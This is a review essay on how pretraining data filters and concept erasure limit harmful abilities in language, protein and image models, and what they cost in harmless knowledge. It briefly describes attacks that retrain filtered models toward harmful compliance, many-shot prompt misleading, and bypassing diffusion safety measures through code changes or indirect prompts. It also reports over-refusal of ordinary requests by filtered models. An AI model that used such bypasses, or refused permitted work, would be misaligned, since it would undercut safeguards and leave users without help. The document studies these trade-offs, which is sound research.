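In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) labelled training text with plain sentences stating whether the text that followed was toxic. This reduced the probability of toxic output by up to 61% and preserved accuracy on five standard tasks. It also improved social bias detection by 1.3%, which is consistent with labels helping a model learn the contrast between toxic and non-toxic text. Li and colleagues found a less favourable trade-off with the same method on Olmo-1B. Toxicity fell from 41.4 to 19.0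 on ToxiGen but only from 31.2 to 30.1 on RealToxicityPrompts, and loss rose from 2.60 to 2.73. The labels may have caused part of that rise, because they make the training text less like ordinary writing.

### Rewriting toxic text

Rewriting is meant to keep the facts in a harmful page but change how they are presented. Maini and colleagues scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and had a language model rewrite those that scored 1 to 3. For pages that scored 4 or 5, they generated short moral lessons and conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. Their models had 1.7 billion parameters. The table shows compliance with harmful requests after the extra mathematics training, the average score on nine standard tests, and the score on one of them, the factual-recall test TriviaQA.

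| Training data | Harmful compliance | Average of nine tests | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web data | 38.8% | 42.8% | 35.2% |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% | 34.6% |
| Pages rated 0, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% | 33.0% |
| The same, plus refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% | 33.3% |

The method made the models safer without lowering the average. Maini and colleagues also argue that rewriting preserves facts that a filter would lose, but their TriviaQA scores don't support this. Filtering alone lowered the score by 0.6 points, and adding the rewritten pages lowered it by another 1.6. One possible reason is that rewriting removes facts too. In one of their examples, the original page describes a postcard of a lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, in 1920. The new version is a conversation in which a parent explains to a child why lynching was wrong, and its opening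 leaves out both the town and the year. The rewritten pages may also have replaced ordinary pages that contained more facts.

Maini and colleagues reduced harmful compliance further, to 8.4%, by scattering a warning marker through unsafe text during pretraining. When the model generates text, a search procedure discards the half of its candidate continuations most likely to lead to the marker. Adding the markers only during later training left compliance at about 30%, so this method, like Korbak and colleagues', seems to work best when it is used from early in training.

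Labelling and rewriting still depend on a classifier, so its mistakes still affect the training data. One classifier that Maini and colleagues considered gave a score of 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure. A filter would remove that article, whereas rewriting would let the language model learn something from it, though perhaps as a refusal or a warning about the sun.

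Rewriting also takes a lot of compute at this scale, since the new data came to more than 100 billion tokens. Other groups have tried it on smaller and more toxic collections. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) used Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 to rewrite 100,000 exchanges from the same 4chan board that Li and colleagues used, in order to remove the abuse while keeping any useful knowledge. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) tested rewritten hate speech by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters on it. Those models had already finished pretraining, so the experiment can't show what a model would lose if it had only ever seen the rewritten version.

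## Removing medicine and dangerous biology from language models

Unlike toxicity filters, filters for dangerous knowledge target a body of facts and methods. When a developer filters out technical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, the benign abilities most at risk are ordinary biology and chemistry. In the most detailed experiment on this kind of loss, Rathi and Radford removed medicine from the training data and measured the effect on biology, a closely related subject. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities even without a filter.

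### Three ways to filter one sentence

An unfiltered model trained on the sentence "The gardener took ibuprofen for her arthritis and went back to pruning roses" learns to predict each word from the words before it.

A document filter gives each page a single score, so it keeps or removes a sentence that mentions roses, ibuprofen and arthritis along with the rest of its page. If the page is about roses, it probably stays in the data, and the model learns from "ibuprofen" and "arthritis" too. If the page is about joint pain, the filter removes it, including what the sentence says about roses.

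A token filter scores each word in its context. Suppose it marks "ibuprofen" and "arthritis" as medical. The developer then has two options:

- **Loss masking** leaves the sentence intact, but training ignores the model's predictions of the two marked words. The model gets no practice at producing them. They still serve as context for the words that follow, so it might pick up a little about them, such as that ibuprofen is something people take.
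- **Token removal** also replaces the marked words with a blank. The model gets "The gardener took [blank] for her [blank] and went back to pruning roses." It learns nothing about either medical word, but it has to predict the rest from a less coherent sentence.

Medical words were scattered widely through the training data, a collection of educational web pages. Rathi and Radford's token classifier found none in about 23% of documents and a few in another 40%. In the remaining 37%, more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and only half of the tokens in those were medical. A document filter therefore throws out the harmless half of the text in flagged pages and leaves medical words in many other pages.

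The document classifier was a worse filter than the token classifier because a page is too large a unit to filter by. Classifying pages more accurately wouldn't fix this. The document classifier was already better at its own task, with an F1 score of 0.94 against the token classifier's 0.89.

### The cost to biology

To compare the methods, Rathi and Radford varied the thresholds so that the filters removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained a 521-million-parameter model on each version of the data. They measured loss on medical research articles, where a high loss means the filter worked, and on biology articles, where a high loss is collateral damage. For the same loss on medicine, token filtering consistently gave a lower loss on biology than document filtering.

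This biology test is somewhat lenient. Rathi and Radford removed the medical articles, then removed the medical words from the rest. The test therefore measures how well a model predicts the non-medical parts of biology. Immunology counted as medicine, so if a model did poorly on a paper about the immune system of mice, the test would count only some of its errors.

The largest models also answered multiple-choice questions, after some extra training in the format. With either kind of filter, they scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no effect on other sciences or on subjects outside science. This pattern is consistent with local damage rather than a generally worse model. The token-filtered models did as well as the document-filtered one on the benign subjects, although they had lost more medical knowledge.

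On common health questions from the public, a language model judged the token-filtered models correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. The filtered models often still attempted an answer. When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Filtering only very slightly reduced performance on ordinary requests unrelated to health, though this result comes from a single run.

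These results look good partly because Rathi and Radford counted anatomy, virology and medical genetics as medicine. A developer who wanted to remove only weapons-relevant virology would have to count most of the drop in those subjects as collateral loss.

Rathi and Radford's definition of medicine covers human physiology and neurology but leaves out psychiatry, public health, epidemiology, pregnancy and childcare. Some of these omitted fields are arguably closer to medicine than most of biology is. They don't report separate scores for these fields, so a loss in epidemiology, for example, could have gone unnoticed.

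### Larger models and stricter filters

Rathi and Radford express the effect of a filter on medicine as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = computing power used to train the filtered model ÷ computing power an unfiltered model needs to reach the same medical loss

For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. After token removal, the model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The slowdown grew with model size for both methods because extra computing power improved medical predictions more slowly in the filtered models than in the unfiltered ones.

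The gap between the two methods is clearly large, but the figure of 7,000 is less certain than the figure of 30. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so computing power rose roughly with the square of the number of parameters. Their smallest model therefore used about 1/900 as much as their largest. A 7,000-fold slowdown lies outside that range, so the figure seems to depend on extending the trend for unfiltered models below the smallest one they trained.

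Scale also affects how much over-removal a model can tolerate. Suppose a strict token filter removes 99% of the medical text and 60% of the biology. The model then needs 2.5 times as much raw text to train on as much biology as before, and 100 times as much to train on as much medicine. A developer who scales up the model and its training data can therefore make up for the lost biology long before the lost medicine.

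Rathi and Radford found a trend of this kind when they trained models of up to 521 million parameters with filters of varying strictness. With enough scale, models trained with stricter filters came closer to the goal of predicting medical text poorly and other text well. But at any given size, stricter filtering made models worse at predicting both, a loss on other text that the developer could offset by using more computing power.

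The researchers attribute this to larger models learning more from each example, which lets them learn biology from whatever remains. But the larger models in this experiment also trained on more text. A model with 521 million parameters processed between eight and nine times as many tokens as one with 61 million, so some of its tolerance could come from the additional biology. Whether it does matters to a developer who already uses nearly all the good biology text available and can't find 2.5 times as much.

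Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from just the few examples that slip through the filter. Their largest model is tiny by 2026 standards, so the experiment can't show whether today's leading models have reached that point.

A developer also can't avoid the loss of biology capability by filtering only late in training. When Rathi and Radford started loss masking 40% of the way through, it was about ten times less effective than when they used it from the start.

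### What errors in the labels do

A token filter needs examples of individual words labelled as medical or not, and few such examples exist. Rathi and Radford made their own with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. They had another language model describe each feature, and kept 600 that concerned medicine. A word counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and stood next to a word already labelled medical. The second rule captures whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". The researchers then trained a much smaller classifier on these labels to process the full training data.

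That classifier disagreed with the labels about 11% of the time. To find out how much errors matter, Rathi and Radford made it worse by flipping some of its decisions at random. If a is its original accuracy and r is the share of decisions flipped, then

error rate = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

Flipping a tenth of the decisions made by a filter with an accuracy of 0.89 raises its error rate from 11% to about 19%. Even small increases above 11% made the filter much less effective at suppressing medicine. Further increases made less difference once the error rate was high.

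The experiment is less informative about collateral loss, because random errors differ from those a classifier makes. A random flip is as likely to affect a word about football as an equally common word about cells, so the damage to ordinary text is spread thinly across all subjects. A classifier's mistakes cluster near the boundary of the target, where they could remove a large share of the biology.

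Label errors can still cause collateral loss indirectly. A developer with a poor classifier has to lower the threshold to catch the same amount of medicine, and the filter then removes more biology. Rathi and Radford recommend lowering the threshold for developers who can't improve their classifier but can train a larger model. Improving the classifier is better where possible. When Rathi and Radford set several classifiers to remove 20% of tokens each, the more accurate ones generally made better filters.

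The labels don't have to be very detailed. Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse at filtering individual words. This is encouraging for subjects such as weapons research, where a sparse autoencoder might lack the right features. But the labels came from models far more capable than the ones Rathi and Radford were training, and a company training the world's most capable model has no better model to label its data.

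### Recognising and refusing medical questions

Rathi and Radford found little sign that removing medical text from a model's training data makes it worse at recognising a medical question. They fitted a probe to each model's internal activity to distinguish medical words from others. The probes were only slightly less accurate on the filtered models than on the unfiltered ones, and the difference shrank as the models grew. Models trained on less toxic text, by contrast, are worse at recognising toxicity.

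They then trained the largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, and tested them on new examples of both:

| Training data | Refusals of health questions | Refusals of ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Token removal | About twice as many as the unfiltered model | No notable increase |
| Loss masking | Slightly fewer than the unfiltered model | Almost none |
| Document filtering | Only slightly more than of ordinary requests | Many |

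The document-filtered model's refusals of ordinary requests, such as help with a letter, are also a collateral loss. They may be partly due to how Rathi and Radford taught refusal. When they trained the models to produce a single refusal marker instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model refused few ordinary requests.

Rathi and Radford think that refusing medical questions is easy for a filtered model because it only has to separate words it has trained on from words it hasn't. This doesn't work for toxicity, because insults often consist of common words that a model trained on clean text knows from other contexts. The same explanation could account for the document-filtered model's difficulty. It had trained on the medical words left in ordinary pages, so they were less clearly unfamiliar, but it had not learned enough medicine to recognise the subject in the normal way.

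If filtered models rely on unfamiliarity, they should have trouble telling medical subjects apart, since every medical subject is unfamiliar to them. Rathi and Radford tested this with research articles on neurology and infectious disease. Probes on the token-filtered models were much worse at distinguishing the two than probes on the unfiltered or document-filtered models. The test covered only models with 61 million parameters, so the gap may narrow in larger models, as it did for recognising medicine in general.

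This weakness would matter more for dangerous biology than for medicine. A company might want its model to explain how vaccines work but not how to make a virus spread more easily. If a filter has removed most of both subjects, later training may be unable to teach the model the difference. The model might also refuse questions on any subject that was rare in its training data, such as an obscure area of law. Rathi and Radford's test would not reveal this, because its ordinary requests were everyday tasks.

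O'Brien and colleagues offer a related explanation for why filtering seems to work better on dangerous knowledge than on toxicity. They suggest that a filter can remove scientific facts because these are precise and a model learns them from a small part of its data. Being rude or complying with a harmful request, however, is a tendency that takes no special knowledge. They attacked a filtered model that Maini and colleagues had trained on safe web pages. It was only slightly harder than an unfiltered model to retrain for harmful answers, and it was easier to mislead with a prompt full of examples of such answers. The models had only 1.7 billion parameters, and the explanation remains a hypothesis.

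### General knowledge after filtering for dangerous biology

O'Brien and colleagues used larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters, and a target closer to developers' concerns. Besides the strict filter (the word list alone) and the mild one (the list followed by a classifier), they tested a very mild filter, which removed a document only if the classifier gave it more than a 50% chance of concerning the target. The final phase of training used more scientific text than the main phase, and they tried different filters in each.

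The table gives accuracy in percent, from the model card for *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* by EleutherAI, the non-profit that released the models. Guessing would score 25% on the dangerous-biology questions. MMLU covers 57 school, university and professional subjects, and PIQA tests common sense about physical objects. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, and in HellaSwag, it predicts what happens next in an everyday situation.

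| Main phase | Final phase | Dangerous biology | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 36.3 | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 |
| Very mild | Very mild | 29.4 | 44.1 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 55.3 |
| Mild | Mild | 25.7 | 43.9 | 78.4 | 51.8 | 55.4 |
| Mild | Strict | 25.2 | 43.2 | 77.2 | 48.9 | 55.7 |
| Strict | Mild | 26.8 | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 |
| Strict | Strict | 24.4 | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 |

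The clearest loss is in MMLU. The two models trained with the strict filter in the final phase scored about 1.7 points below the unfiltered model, while the two with the mild filter scored 1.0 and 0.1 points below it. The strict filter may have removed harmless science that the mild one kept, but the difference could also be chance. Before the final phase, the strictly filtered model scored 43.5 on MMLU, the unfiltered one 42.8 and the mildly filtered one 41.0. It's hard to see why a mild filter would do more harm than a strict one, so training runs probably differ by a point or two for unrelated reasons.

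The apparent gains are no more reliable. The model with the strict filter followed by the mild one had the best average on the four general tests, at 57.9% compared with 56.1% for the unfiltered model. Nearly all of that difference comes from LAMBADA, where scores varied widely with no obvious pattern.

O'Brien and colleagues write that they were surprised the filters did so little harm, since the word list alone removed roughly a tenth of the data. They came to see removing too little as a more common concern than removing too much. Their general-knowledge results support this view. The very mild filter removed 2% of the documents in the final phase, compared with 5% for the mild filter. The model trained with the very mild filter scored only 0.2 points higher on MMLU, but also scored 3.7 points higher on dangerous knowledge.

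### Ordinary biology and chemistry

General tests provide little information about what a model knows of the topics closest to the target, and the filters certainly removed material on those topics. On a labelled test set that included web pages, the word list caught 98% of the documents about the target, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were about the target. Its 6,178 terms included "bioinformatics" and "Taq DNA polymerase", an enzyme that laboratories routinely use to copy DNA. The strict filter removed any document that contained at least two such terms.

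Even the mild filter removed an article about oil prices and a page about a basketball tournament, apparently because both mentioned Covid-19. These errors are harmless because the model can learn about oil and basketball from many other pages. The filter also removed a report on how immune cells damage transplanted lungs. Losing many such documents could make a model worse at immunology without visibly changing its average MMLU score.

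O'Brien and colleagues did score school and college biology separately, which is a better test of collateral loss. But they show the results only in a chart, and in their conference paper they claim no apparent net loss only for "non-bio capabilities". The biology test has just 454 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 2.3 points, and a loss of three or four points would be hard to detect. The test also leaves out the subjects closest to the target, such as virology. EleutherAI has released both the filtered and the unfiltered models, so other researchers could test those subjects without training anything.

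Chen and colleagues looked more directly at the effect on related harmless subjects. They trained pairs of models on filtered and unfiltered data and tried a range of filter thresholds. When a filter for weapons knowledge was too aggressive, the main loss was in harmless chemistry and biology. They therefore compared their filters by how much weapons knowledge each removed for a given loss in those two subjects. Adding a list of dangerous names to the best classifier didn't consistently improve the trade-off, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the documents containing those names.

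At the threshold they chose, Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in chemistry and biology, general knowledge, prose, code or mathematics. The mathematics scores were noisy, and filtering appeared to raise them at some thresholds and lower them at others. This is good evidence that a developer can remove some dangerous knowledge without measurable harm to related knowledge. But the filter reduced the model's margin over chance on the weapons questions by only a third. Their results at more aggressive thresholds suggest that a filter that removed nearly all of that margin might well noticeably damage chemistry and biology.

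The two experiments therefore don't show exactly how much ordinary biology a model loses when nearly all its dangerous knowledge is removed. O'Brien and colleagues reduced scores on dangerous knowledge almost to chance but gave no exact scores for ordinary biology. Chen and colleagues measured related subjects carefully but left much of the dangerous knowledge in place. Rathi and Radford's experiment comes closest, with medical exam scores near chance and a slight loss in biology, but their target was much broader than weapons research and they had the advantage of filtering individual words.

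Some of the lost knowledge may be easy to supply in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant one. The filter had evidently removed facts but left the models able to read about the subject. A vaccine researcher could fill some gaps by giving the model the right papers, although someone with worse intentions could do the same. The test used short passages that contained the answer, so it doesn't show whether a filtered model could combine facts from many papers or notice what a passage had left out.

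### What developers disclose

Published results on the effects of a filter, like those above, are unusual. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed the public documents of leading developers in 2025 and found several that mentioned filtering harmful material from pretraining data. None of these documents gave precise details of what the developer had removed, how much, by what method, or how it had judged the results. They suggest that companies keep their training methods private because of competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits.

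A developer may not know the full extent of the capability loss its own filter causes. Measuring it properly requires training a second version of the finished model on unfiltered data, which would roughly double the cost of pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues spent $476,000 in total on pretraining runs, and their models were small. Training pairs of smaller models, as Chen and colleagues did, is cheaper, but a developer can only estimate from them what would happen in a much larger model.

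Anthropic says that some knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly, so filtering may have a limit that better classifiers can't overcome. It made this point in describing GRAM, an experimental method for controlling access to such knowledge. Anthropic has not tested GRAM at the scale of its leading models, and it measured the results by how well the models predicted text, which doesn't show how much a biologist or chemist would lose in practice.

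## Removing viruses from protein models

Text about dangerous biology is mixed with text about ordinary biology, so a filter for language models has to estimate which text to remove. Protein databases usually label each sequence with the organism it came from, so a developer who wants to remove viruses can mostly rely on the labels. Filtering experiments on protein models therefore give an idea of how much collateral loss remains when the filter makes few mistakes.

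### What a protein model learns

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, each standing for one of the 20 standard amino acids. A protein language model typically trains on millions of these strings, learning to predict hidden letters from the rest. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian*, an introduction to one such model, explains that this teaches the model some biology because evolution keeps only mutations compatible with a protein's function. The surviving patterns therefore reflect what the protein does and how it folds. Researchers can use the model to estimate whether a mutation would damage a protein, or which parts of the folded chain touch.

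Developers often release protein models openly, and some worry that a model that performs well on viral proteins could help someone design a dangerous virus. In *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, Hayes and Rives (2025) describe removing viral sequences from the training data of the open model ESM3-open as a precaution. They expected this to weaken the model mainly on viral proteins, because a protein model's performance on a protein depends closely on how many similar sequences it trained on.

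### A target with labels

Viruses are less entangled with harmless material than most targets are. Each training example for a protein model is a single protein, usually from a known organism. Trained models also represent viral and cellular proteins differently. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (Bigot, Bhasin et al., 2026) found that a simple classifier could use the internal activity of the larger ESM models to tell human viruses' proteins from cellular ones almost perfectly. The paper also estimates that cellular proteins outnumber viral ones by about 119 to 1 in the models' training data, so removing viruses leaves nearly all of the data.

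The boundary between viral and cellular proteins is blurred in places. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, use an enzyme called reverse transcriptase. Related enzymes occur in retrotransposons, stretches of DNA that copy themselves to new places in the genomes of plants, animals and fungi. A protein can therefore be labeled cellular even though it closely resembles a viral one.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested several choices of which proteins to filter out. They started with almost 50 million proteins and removed four sets, each containing the one above it in the table.

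| Removed proteins | Number | Share of data |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses and their close non-viral relatives | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

Database labels can identify a protein as viral, but they were less useful for narrower targets. The researchers removed a whole family of viruses if any of its members infects humans, so they also removed some viruses that infect only animals. People have to judge which viruses are dangerous, so the researchers needed government control lists and several manual corrections to identify the most dangerous ones for their tests.

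### The effect on viral and non-viral proteins

Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the ESM-2 design. At each size, the filtered and unfiltered models trained for the same number of steps on the same number of tokens. The researchers then tested three abilities:

- **Predicting hidden amino acids.** They measured loss in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms.
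- **Predicting the effects of mutations.** They compared each model's ranking of mutations with the results of 217 laboratory experiments, 31 of them on viral proteins. A rank correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.
- **Predicting contacts.** They measured how often a model's top predictions correctly identified amino acids that are far apart in the chain but touch when the protein folds.

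The table compares the 3-billion-parameter model trained without viruses with its unfiltered twin.

| Ability | Change on viral proteins | Change on non-viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden amino acids (loss; higher is worse) | +0.173 nats | Within 0.008 nats |
| Mutation effects (rank correlation) | −0.124 | Less than 0.009 in either direction |
| Contacts (precision) | −2.8 percentage points | +0.6 percentage points |

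A rise of 0.173 nats means the model gave the correct amino acid about 16% less probability on average. A change of 0.008 nats is less than 1%. The filter also removed most of the benefit of using a larger model for viruses. Between the smallest and largest models, the rank correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. On non-viral mutations, the gains were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231. The gap on viral mutations therefore grew with model size, which matches what Rathi and Radford found in language models.

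The small improvement in non-viral contact prediction is probably not a dependable benefit of filtering. At 650 million parameters, the change ranged from −0.57 to +0.73 percentage points across the four filters. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so their significance tests don't account for differences between training runs. This uncertainty matters much less for the viral results, because the loss on viral proteins grew with each increase in model size.

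### Uneven losses and transfer

At 3 billion parameters, retroviruses accounted for about 77.5% of the total rise in loss among viral families with at least 20 test proteins. They make up about 3% of the removed viral proteins but 18% of the viral test proteins, so a test set with the same share of retroviruses as the removed data would have shown a smaller average rise in loss.

Retroviruses also accounted for just over half of the total decline in the mutation results. The rank correlation fell by 0.342 across six retroviral experiments, but by only 0.018 across nine experiments on the family that includes influenza. It fell by 0.294 for the family that includes dengue and Zika, but that figure comes from only three experiments, so the true change could be close to zero.

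A drop may be small because the unfiltered model already predicted that family poorly, rather than because non-viral proteins made up for the missing viruses. This is a likely explanation for influenza, since Bigot and colleagues found that even a 6-billion-parameter model trained with viruses predicted most proteins in influenza's family poorly. Maiwald and colleagues found more generally that the families their unfiltered models predicted best tended to get worse the most after filtering. Those models predicted retroviruses best by a wide margin, with a loss of 1.05 nats compared with 1.64 for the next-best family.

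Bigot and colleagues suggest that retroviruses are easier to model because cells contain related proteins. But when a model was trained without viruses, its performance on retroviruses fell sharply, even though its training data still included those cellular proteins. Perhaps the cellular proteins help a model learn from retroviral sequences but can't replace those sequences.

Transfer also seems to depend on the task. In the two largest models, filtering worsened predictions of viral fitness more than predictions of viral proteins' stability. Stability, or how well a protein holds its folded shape, depends on the physics of folding, which is the same in viruses and cells. Fitness, such as how well a virus replicates, depends more on the particular virus and its host. A model could therefore learn from non-viral proteins much of what it needs to predict stability. The evidence is limited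 because only six of the viral experiments in the main collection measured stability, and they used different proteins from the 21 that measured fitness. If retroviruses were more common among the fitness experiments, they could explain part of the difference.

### Removing non-viral relatives too

Comparing the two broadest filters shows how much the larger models had learned about viruses from related non-viral proteins.

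| Model size (parameters) | Rise in viral loss after removing viruses (nats) | Further rise after removing relatives too (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.0005 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.0007 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.012 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.036 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.086 |

Removing the relatives as well increased the damage to viral predictions by half in the 3-billion-parameter model. In the two smallest models, the increase was too small to distinguish from zero. Larger models apparently learn more from distant relatives, so a filter that removes only the sequences labeled viral leaves them more useful training data.

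Removing the relatives also tests deliberate over-removal. About 1.9 million of the removed proteins were not viral, so the filter's precision for viruses was only 18%. Yet average non-viral loss stayed within 0.006 nats of the unfiltered model's. Clear labels therefore can't be the only reason for the low collateral loss. The model evidently learned nearly as much about non-viral proteins from the remaining 47 million proteins as it would have from the full dataset.

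That average could still hide damage to the relatives, which are only about 4% of non-viral proteins. In a larger test of the 650-million-parameter models, removing both groups raised non-viral loss by 0.002 nats. If the relatives accounted for the whole increase, their own loss rose by about 0.05 nats, a third of the 0.147-nat rise for viruses in the same test. Maiwald and colleagues don't report a separate score for the relatives, the harmless proteins most exposed to the filter.

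### Teaching viruses back

Further training can restore the removed ability, but in the 650-million-parameter models it also raised loss on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026 nats, more than filtering had. The later training probably overwrote a little of what the models had already learned. Knowledge of viruses is unlikely to be the cause, because the unfiltered model learned about viral and non-viral proteins together without this increase in loss. Contact prediction for non-viral proteins improved by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points after the further training.

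### ESM3-open and Evo 2

Hayes and Rives had already found a similar pattern in ESM3-open, which has 1.4 billion parameters. They listed about 4 million sequences that carried a viral label and resembled almost only other viral sequences. They added proteins from a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, then removed the 10.6 million training sequences that closely matched either list. The model still trained on 2.78 billion natural proteins, according to Biohub's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*.

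ESM3-open also accepts keywords that describe a protein's function. The developers removed 14% of these because of links to viruses or toxins, but kept terms such as "extracellular region" that also apply to harmless proteins.

ESM3-open's rank correlation on viral mutations was 0.17, compared with 0.28 for an unfiltered model trained with the same computing power. ESM3-open did no better than a standard table of amino acid substitutions, which contains no information about particular protein families. On non-viral mutations, it scored 0.45 and the unfiltered model scored 0.46. The loss was much smaller for predicting the structures of viral proteins, where ESM3-open's accuracy was 0.56 and the unfiltered model's was 0.60, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is consistent with knowledge of how proteins fold transferring from cells to viruses more easily than knowledge of viral fitness. Hayes and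 Rives also report a very slight loss in structure prediction for proteins in general.

Evo 2, from the Arc Institute and its partners, is trained on DNA instead of proteins. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, reports that the training data excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, so that the open model would not spread the ability to design viruses that cause human disease, but kept bacteriophages, which infect bacteria. The model's predictions did not correlate with measured fitness for human viral proteins, but were competitive with those of leading protein models for bacterial and human proteins. Without an unfiltered version of Evo 2 for comparison, these results can't show how much capability the exclusion removed.

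Labels of origin are also less precise for whole genomes than for single proteins. Many bacterial genomes contain DNA from viruses that inserted themselves there, and Brixi and colleagues found a feature inside Evo 2 that responds to these regions. To remove all viral DNA from such data, a developer would have to cut pieces out of genomes labelled as bacterial.

### Vaccine research inside the target

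In these experiments, worse predictions about viruses count as a success, but many people use such predictions for harmless purposes. Biohub lists an early warning system for COVID-19 among the uses of earlier ESM models. *Pathogen genomic surveillance and the AI revolution* describes how other researchers have used ESM-2 to predict which changes the virus's spike protein could tolerate. Similar models can identify mutations that help influenza or HIV escape the immune system, and the review *Large language models for biological sequence analysis in infectious disease research* notes that this can inform vaccine design. A vaccine researcher would find a model trained without viruses less useful, but none of that loss would appear in the model's non-viral scores.

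When Maiwald and colleagues removed all viruses from the training data of a 650-million-parameter model, about 6% of the rise in loss on viral proteins came from pathogens on the control lists. About 82% came from other viruses in families that infect humans. The test contained fewer proteins from the listed pathogens, and their average rise per protein was also much smaller. For a developer worried only about the listed pathogens, most of the measured damage would be collateral.

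A narrower filter could avoid some of this. When the researchers removed either just the viral families that infect humans or just those that infect eukaryotes, the damage to models with 650 million parameters was mostly limited to the removed families. The apparent exceptions were mainly families with few test proteins, whose scores are noisy. So a developer could probably remove human viruses and keep most of a model's knowledge of bacteriophages, which some doctors use to treat bacterial infections.

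According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), more than 100 researchers have endorsed a framework that would restrict a narrow band of biological data and leave most open. The results for separate viral families suggest that such limits could be selective. But Maiwald and colleagues did not train a model with only the listed pathogens removed from its data, so they didn't measure how much useful knowledge of related viruses it would keep.

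## Erasing a concept from a trained image model

Training a new image generator on filtered data is expensive, so most research on removing visual concepts starts with an already trained generator. Erasing a concept from it can damage features that it also uses to generate related, harmless concepts.

### Three ways to erase a concept

Most of these generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until a picture remains. At each step, the network predicts the noise with the user's prompt and again with an empty one. The difference between the two predictions gives the direction in which the prompt shifts the picture. The prompt's words reach the network as embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. In the cross-attention layers, one matrix uses these embeddings to help determine where in the picture a word has an effect,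 and another determines what appears there.

**Closed-form edits** change those matrices in a single calculation. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HOSE*, describe the usual approach. Let W be the original matrix, Δ the change to it, E the embedding of the concept to erase, T that of a harmless replacement, and P the embeddings of concepts to preserve. The edit minimises

‖(W + Δ)(E − T)‖² + λ‖ΔP‖²

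The first term is small when the edited matrix treats the erased concept like its replacement, and the second is small when the matrix treats the preserved concepts as it did before the edit. Setting λ too low harms picture quality, and setting it too high leaves the erasure incomplete. Wei and colleagues instead allow only changes that have almost no effect on the preserved embeddings. Their method cut harmful content by 80% but still reduced picture quality somewhat.

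An edit that preserves the concepts on a developer's list can still change harmless concepts that aren't on it. Suppose the erased concept's embedding has 0.99 units in a direction the developer wants to preserve and 0.14 units in a perpendicular direction. An edit restricted to the perpendicular direction must be about seven times as strong as an unrestricted one to have the same effect on the erased concept. An unlisted harmless concept with 0.1 units in the perpendicular direction then changes by about 70% as much as the erased concept does.

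**Fine-tuning** trains the network further. In the method ESD, a copy of the model learns to move away from the target whenever the prompt names it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated REtained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, give the prediction that the copy learns to make:

new prediction(target) = old prediction(empty) − η × [old prediction(target) − old prediction(empty)]

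*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) erased nudity by training on the single prompt "nudity" with the strength, η, set to 1. Later methods try to stop users from bringing the target back with indirect prompts. STEREO, for example, searches for embeddings that still produce the target after a partial erasure, then trains the model against all of those embeddings.

**Interventions during generation** do not change the model's weights. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) steers each step away from the target concept, SEOT alters the prompt's embeddings, and SAeUron switches off selected internal features. These methods change how the model generates the image, whereas a safety checker inspects the finished image. They need little or no training, but *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that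 users may be able to bypass them with simple code changes.

### Measuring overlap inside the network

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) argue in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* that no method can thoroughly erase an entangled concept without affecting neighbouring concepts. They use "entanglement" to mean overlap inside the model, not shared training examples.

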